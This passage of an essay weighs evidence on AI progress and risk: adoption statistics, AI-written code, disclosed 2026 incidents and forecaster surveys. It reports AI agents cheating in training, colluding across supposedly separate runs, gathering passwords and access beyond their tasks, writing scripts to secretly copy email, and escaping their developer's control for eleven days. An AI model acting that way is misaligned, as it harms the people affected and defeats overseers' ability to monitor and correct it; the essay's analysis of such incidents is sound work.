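With *s* at 26 percent, research would go about 1.35 times as fast; at 50 percent, twice as fast; and at 90 percent, ten times as fast. The real gains are probably smaller, since Claude isn't instantaneous and somebody has to check its work. So it's hard to predict from a slow pace of progress today what will happen if the share keeps rising, or to predict progress from a rising share if the last tenth of the work turns out to need people.

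One small experiment suggests that part of the work still needs people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both sets of results. Narayanan and Kapoor have said they would have to reconsider their view if agents began to pass this kind of test regularly.

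### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

Evidence from outside the AI companies fits the normal-technology view well. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. That is quick for a new technology, but nearly four in five firms still had not reported using AI.

Even where people adopt AI, much of the gain doesn't reach the final output, as Edison's customers found with electric motors. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to review the code, decide what to build and find users for it.

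This evidence counts against anyone who expected an economic transformation by now. It is much weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI companies will be the boldest adopters. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026. The company has a strong incentive to advertise that figure, but even half of it would put Anthropic far ahead of the average firm.

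Slow adoption is poor evidence that AI is safe. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It had no customers, so a survey of firms would have put its adoption at zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that harm comes with deployment doesn't cover such a model, because a capable agent that can reach the outside world can do harm while its makers are still testing it.

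### What developers can't verify

Advocates also say that AI developers don't understand what they are building, and the companies themselves have provided a good deal of evidence for this.

OpenAI can partly explain its agents' behaviour. It found that elaborate cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training had rewarded it. Messages between agents that should have worked separately also increased, probably because other training had taught models to work in teams. But OpenAI worked this out afterwards, using monitoring software it had improved by studying the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants to know whether investigators can trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and whether a developer's remedies address the cause.

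Developers can sometimes only guess why an AI system behaved as it did. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who had no right to it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

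Anthropic has revised its assurances about its models. In its first risk report, in February 2026, it rated the risk from them as very low. It later discovered that it had left its filters against biological weapons off in 133 million conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company changed the February rating to low and said it was now more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Anthropic had also once said that its models gave little help with dangerous biological research, but it wrote in a later report that for its current models "we cannot make that same assurance" (quoted by WDBO).

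Outsiders know even less. The security company Manifold collected 59 public reports of agents doing harm that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* says Manifold found that only 24 percent fully disclosed the cause and only 12 percent named the exact model. Half came more than 70 days after the first event. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, but these are simple counts that anyone could repeat.

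This sort of ignorance is consistent with both views, since makers of steam boilers also learned about their products from explosions. AI is unusual in that its developers have complete records, can run the same model again as often as they like, and still can't say with confidence why it did what it did. By contrast, the engineers at Three Mile Island could eventually list the valves and mistakes involved in the accident. However, models currently write out much of their reasoning in something close to English, which made the Hugging Face investigation possible. This advantage may not last if agents get better at disguising their records.

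### From a break-in to extinction

Stuart Russell told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He also said that OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's computers. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that events are now confirming arguments that were once theoretical, and that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

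OpenAI lost control of its agents from 8 July until it noticed on 19 July. It then stopped the runs. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, observes that the agents never copied themselves to other computers, so they always depended on machines that OpenAI could switch off. They were trying to pass a test and had no plan to survive. Anthropic saw no sign in its own cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

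The AI systems did behave as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts in one respect. OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. An advocate of regulation can fairly call this a small and clumsy version of the behaviour Russell described with his coffee robot.

But extinction requires much more than that. Suppose it takes an AI with aims that conflict with human survival, the ability to keep going when people try to stop it, and the means to kill everyone. Someone who gives these steps probabilities of 30, 10 and 10 percent, each assuming the ones before it, gets

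0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3 percent

If she doubles the first probability because of the events of 2026, the total also doubles, to 0.6 percent. She can learn very little about the last step from the break-in, because an agent that can read a company's database is no closer to being able to kill eight billion people. So evidence that current systems act autonomously isn't in itself evidence that they could cause extinction. It matters to someone who already has separate reasons to think the later steps plausible, but someone who thinks those steps are impossible should hardly change their estimate because of it.

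### What forecasters expect

Nobody can measure the later steps, so the remaining evidence is what informed people believe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament whose forecasts Clancy used in his study of science. In 2022 it asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely AI was to cause a disaster by 2100, and had them argue with each other for months. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers a broader question, which covered permanent loss of human control as well as extinction and set no date.

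| Who | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% |
| AI experts in the tournament | The same | 12% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 5% |

Answers varied widely around the medians. In the survey, a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 14 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more. In the tournament, months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups. They had mostly read the same arguments, so missing information probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

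Superforecasters have a better general record than experts, but not on AI. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The institute found no clear relation between how well people had predicted such near-term events and how much they worried about extinction, so the experts' better record on AI gives little reason to prefer their view of the danger. The forecasts also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

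The difference between 0.38 and 3 percent matters a great deal for policy. In the earlier calculation, a one-year delay had to cut the risk by 0.07 percentage points. That is about a fortieth of the risk on the experts' figure of 3 percent, but almost a fifth on the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent, which is a lot to expect from one year's research.
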